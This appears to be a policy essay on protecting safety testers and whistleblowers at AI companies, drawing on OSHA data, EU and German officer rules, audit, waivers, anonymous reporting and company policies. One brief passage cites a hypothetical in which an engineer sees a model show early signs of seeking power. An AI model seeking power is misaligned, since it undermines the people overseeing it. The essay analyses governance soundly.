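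Most of these employees lost before anyone decided why the employer had acted. OSHA based about two-thirds of its rejections on other legal requirements, and judges based 95% of theirs on them. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline for filing a complaint, which Congress later extended to 180 days. When judges considered the employer's reasons, employees won 55.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% at OSHA. Moberly concluded that OSHA was asking employees to prove too much, although the 55.6% figure can come from only about nine cases.

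By mid-2010 the department had upheld 25 claims and rejected 1,066 (Center for Public Integrity, 2010). Lawyers for employers said the claims were weak. But the department's inspector general found that about 80% of the retaliation investigations in the year to October 2009 had skipped at least one essential step (Safety+Health, *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*). Weak claims and incomplete investigations could both have contributed to the rejections.

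Newer figures from OSHA include settlements. Added together, they give these results for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in the fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1% |
| The two sides settled | 156 | 19% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58% |
| The employee moved the case to federal court | 89 | 11% |
| The employee withdrew the complaint | 83 | 10% |

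So about one employee in five got something from this stage. The figures don't show how much they got, or how many of the others had a good case.

The process is also slow. In the 2025 fiscal year, OSHA cut the average age of its pending retaliation cases from 187 days to 151, which is still longer than the roughly two months OpenAI took to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff of its whistleblower programme fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. The Labor Department has proposed moving Sarbanes-Oxley and 23 other laws to a new Office of Civil Rights.

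These odds are too low to change the decision of the tester in the earlier decision rule, who was 15 points worse off if she alone reported a skipped test. If she has a 20% chance of full compensation for retaliation, roughly the share of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints with a favourable result, her expected loss from retaliation falls from 40 points to 32. Reporting would still leave her 7 points worse off. She would report only if the chance of full compensation were above 37.5%.

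### Evidence that protection changes behaviour

A law can work even if few people win under it, because employers may behave better to avoid lawsuits. The best evidence comes from factories and building sites. Between the 1970s and 1990s, courts in most American states began to let employees sue employers who fired them for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) compared states that adopted this rule at different times. A working-paper version estimated that the rule reduced injury and illness rates by 11–13%. The true effect may be larger, since protected workers have less reason to hide an injury.

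Laws passed by state legislatures improved safety only where the penalties were large enough. The court-made rule let employees claim punitive damages, which can far exceed lost pay. On this evidence, California's SB 53 may deter less than its wording suggests, because it sets no fine for retaliation. The court-made rule had a larger effect in unionised workplaces, where unions could help workers with their claims, but AI companies have hardly any unions.

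Another approach is to make losing a job less costly. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez Cavazos, 2021) examined large increases in American unemployment benefits. When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator. The study also found more violations and penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation seemed more likely, for example because relations with employees were poor.

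Unemployment benefits would make little difference to the tester who lost $600,000 in unvested shares. An AI company could prevent such a loss by letting an enforcer's shares vest if it dismissed her for anything short of serious misconduct. Many executives' contracts already include a similar term for dismissal after a takeover. It would make the tester less afraid of being dismissed, but $600,000 would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

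### Protection from removal

Many companies that handle personal data on a large scale in the European Union must appoint a data protection officer to check that they follow the law. The company is not allowed to tell the officer how to do this work, or to dismiss or penalise them for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management.

A ban on dismissing data protection officers for doing their job still leaves the officer arguing about the company's motive. German law goes further. If a company was required to appoint an officer, it can dismiss them only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal has nothing to do with data protection, so the officer can win without proving retaliation. In 2018 the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its officer, saying that it was restructuring and would outsource her work. The EU's Court of Justice accepted the German rule in 2022,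 provided that companies could still remove an officer who was unqualified or did not do the job. A German court then ruled that the dismissal was invalid.

EU banking law instead requires a bank to get approval from the directors who supervise management before it removes its head of risk. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, says a bank should also generally make the removal public and discuss the reasons with its regulator. A chief executive who gives a pretext would have to repeat it to people who can ask the risk officer for her version. But these rules don't protect her staff. Credit Suisse lost 37 managing directors from its risk function in about two years, and a rule like this would have covered at most one of them.

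A required procedure can delay an enforcer's removal and make it embarrassing, but it can't prevent the removal if the person she checks has the final say. The US president can remove inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without the notice, citing changing priorities. The administration argued that the president had the constitutional power to do so. That September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals broke the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again.

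Anthropic's policy does not limit who can remove its Responsible Scaling Officer. The company could require both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a removal, and could publish the reasons. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are more exposed, because they serve one-year terms and anyone who wants another has a reason to please the leaders who appoint them. A non-renewable five-year term would remove that pressure.

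There seems to be little evidence on whether protected officers find or stop more breaches than unprotected ones. Companies can also get around limits on removing an officer by cutting her staff or leaving her out of meetings, so her budget and access need protection too.

### A reporting line to the board

An enforcer who reports to the board can go to the directors when her boss is the problem. Large companies normally have an internal audit team, which checks whether risk management works and reports to a committee of directors.

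Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002. After her team began investigating suspicious accounts, the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. Sullivan was one of her bosses, but she could also go to the chairman of the board's audit committee, and she did. Within weeks the company dismissed Sullivan and announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion of expenses.

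Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should have internal audit teams, which could receive whistleblowers' reports. In his example, an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An auditor could take the warning to the board of directors, and because the auditor works for the company, confidential details would stay inside it.

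Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Companies that pay for a good audit team may be better run anyway, so these studies don't prove that the auditors caused the improvements. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI.

Reporting to the board gives enforcers little protection if the board itself is weak. Three of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman lost their own seats. Directors who depend on managers for all their information can't do much to protect enforcers either, which is one reason to let auditors choose what to investigate.

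### Written and logged waivers

A signed waiver lets an enforcer explain why a rule doesn't apply to the chief scientist, but the case of the energy company Enron shows that a signature is not enough. In 1999, Enron's board formally waived its code of conduct so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with the company. Directors then supervised him poorly, and the partnerships helped hide the losses that ruined Enron. Since then, American public companies have had to disclose any waiver of their ethics code for the chief executive or top finance staff within four business days.

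The disclosure rule also covers an "implicit waiver", where an executive officer learns of a serious departure from the code and the company does nothing about it within a reasonable time. That is close to the definition of an informal exemption. The rule will apply to AI companies that list shares in the United States, but it concerns ethics codes rather than safety frameworks. A company could copy the idea by treating any known, uncorrected breach of its framework as a waiver that it must report to the board.

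Waivers can become routine. In 1985 NASA restricted shuttle launches because of damage to the seals in the booster rockets, then waived the restriction for flight after flight, including Challenger's fatal launch. NASA documented the waivers but had no system to make sure senior managers saw them. An AI company could limit this by having waivers expire after a fixed time and requiring the board to either change a rule or start enforcing it after, say, a third waiver.

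### Anonymous channels and independent investigations

Anonymity prevents retaliation by hiding who made a report. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA also waives some penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, so people evidently trust it. But most of the reports describe mistakes others can learn from, and reporting a boss's misconduct is riskier.

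Executives may try to find out who wrote a report. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security team to identify the author of an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit. The team failed. British regulators fined Staley about £642,000 in 2018, but Barclays kept him in the job. According to AIWI, which relied on public reports and did not ask the company, OpenAI built a tool that searches internal messages to identify employees who had access to leaked information. Searching for a leaker is different from unmasking someone who used an official hotline, but employees who know about the tool may doubt that the hotline is safe.

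An anonymous report also has to reach an investigator who is willing to act on it. HBOS chose its own auditor to examine Paul Moore's removal, and OpenAI published only a summary of a law firm's review of Sam Altman's removal. British financial regulators can order a firm to pay for a review by an outside expert, and since 2013 they have been able to appoint the expert themselves. That arrangement is better because the firm's managers can't choose the investigator or set the questions.

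No regulator has a comparable role in complaints about AI executives. A company could let independent directors choose the investigator from a list agreed before anyone knows who will be investigated. This works less well if the complaint is about the directors, or if the company keeps the findings secret.

### Outside reviewers who can talk to staff

Outsiders who speak to staff in private can learn about a breach without any employee having to make a complaint. If a reviewer interviews 30 people and then reports a skipped test, managers will find it hard to tell who mentioned it. US nuclear plants have worked this way for decades, with government inspectors who have offices on site and can go where they like. The inspectors move to another plant after at most seven years so that they don't grow too friendly with the staff.

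In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how an independent firm could check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. They cite research suggesting that people perform better when they expect an audit, and that employees may tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. But employees may also censor themselves, and reviewers may leak what they learn. A worker at Amazon's cloud business found a weakness during a security review, then used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One.

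The cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues describe relies on documents such as public statements and organisation charts. Only the "more ambitious" version includes staff interviews, so a company that wants to save money would cut the part that helps its enforcers most. The reviewer also needs freedom to publish. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies a score of zero on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators report without interference.

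Staff also need to know in advance what they may tell a reviewer, as Tomek Korbak's disputed dismissal from OpenAI illustrates. The company's contract with the reviewer could list the permitted topics and bar the company from punishing staff for answering questions about them.

### Financial rewards

Financial rewards can make reporting worth the risk of retaliation, though they don't prevent it. Under the False Claims Act, some whistleblowers have received millions of dollars from fraud suits. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied appeals court decisions that made these rewards more generous. Larger rewards led to more lawsuits, longer government investigations, and a higher share of cases that the government chose to join. If the rewards had attracted mostly worthless claims, the government would probably have joined a smaller share.

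The reward comes out of the money recovered, but when a company skips a biological weapons test, there is usually no money to recover. An AI version would have to pay rewards from fines instead. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and 30% of that would be $300,000, half the value of the shares the tester lost.

Rewards could also damage the enforcer's standing. Colleagues who know she might profit from their breaches have more reason to keep things from her, and she has more reason to let a small breach grow. The SEC restricts rewards for compliance staff for this reason. Guaranteeing an enforcer's pay during a dispute would avoid both problems, because she would gain nothing by finding a breach.

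### What the companies promise

In January 2026, OpenAI published a revised Raising Concerns Policy, which bans retaliation. According to OpenAI (2026), the compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and "certain issues" may go to the board's audit committee.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written in late 2025, objected that the legal team would also have to defend the company against the person complaining. The security team has a similar conflict. It investigated Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for suspected leaks in September 2026, and it is one of the teams that would handle a complaint about such an investigation.

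Anthropic has also published a whistleblowing policy. In its safety framework, the company promised an anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer and protection from retaliation. Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed less about AI whistleblowing in particular, although Alphabet's and Meta's codes of conduct ban retaliation in general terms. Neither Alphabet nor Meta answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy for AI whistleblowers.

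| Company | What it has said publicly | Disputes or complaints on record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy with a hotline and a ban on retaliation | Three safety researchers dispute their dismissals in 2026 |
| Anthropic | A published policy and commitments in its safety framework | The Future of Life Institute knew of none between mid and late 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | The disputes over Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell |
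| Meta | A general code of conduct | A legal order restricts what a former policy director can say about the company; Meta says she agreed to the terms |
| xAI | A promise in its safety framework to protect whistleblowers | Devin Kim's lawsuit |

The record in the table depends partly on publicity. In its AI safety index, the Future of Life Institute found no reported whistleblower cases at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. This could mean that their staff are content or afraid, or that journalists have less access to them.

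Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 at 90% for "speak-up culture", Microsoft and xAI at 75%, and OpenAI at 25%. OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate, even though the separate policy does promise this. The Future of Life Institute, which looked at other documents, gave xAI zero for protecting staff who report safety problems. A high score may therefore show only that a company included the expected wording in the document being scored.

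Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer interviewed him. The number of reports would be more informative if companies also published how many people who reported under their own names were still in the same job a year later, compared with similar colleagues.

### Objections

Stronger protection gives people who expect to be fired for poor performance more reason to file a complaint first. Managers may also keep a weak tester because removing her would be too much trouble, which is bad for both safety and the company.

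*The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (2006), by the economists David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab, found no robust effect on employment or wages from the court-made rule that Johnson and colleagues linked to fewer injuries. This suggests that a narrow ban on retaliatory firing does little economic harm. A broader rule, which held employers to implied promises of job security, did reduce employment. German-style tenure is broader still, so it makes more sense for two or three named posts than for a whole testing department. Other testers could have a lighter protection, such as a requirement that a second manager, from outside their team, approve any dismissal or poor rating within a year of a report.

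Executives' fear of leaks is reasonable. Good internal channels should make leaks less likely, and in four of the six named cases AIWI has published, the employee reported internally first. Those cases leave out everyone whose company fixed the problem, so they are weak evidence of how often internal channels work. Protecting employees who contact outside evaluators creates some risk of leaks, and a company could reasonably decline to protect disclosure of model designs that are irrelevant to the evaluators' questions.

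The objection about technical disagreement is harder to answer. Two competent researchers can disagree about whether a test is good enough, and if one has legal protection, both may start to write every email with a future judge in mind. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles most such disagreements without lawyers. Technical staff who disagree with a decision can file a formal dissent. A small panel, which includes someone from a list the dissenter proposes, reviews the dissent, and the dissenter can appeal to a senior official.

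OpenAI's proposed dissent reports resemble the first half of this process, but executives would review them, and the dissenter would have no say in which ones. Even the nuclear commission's version has not removed the fear of reprisal. In a 2018 study by the commission, some employees who had used the process said it had harmed their careers. After a panel settles whether a test was adequate, the dissenter's usual manager still writes her next performance review.
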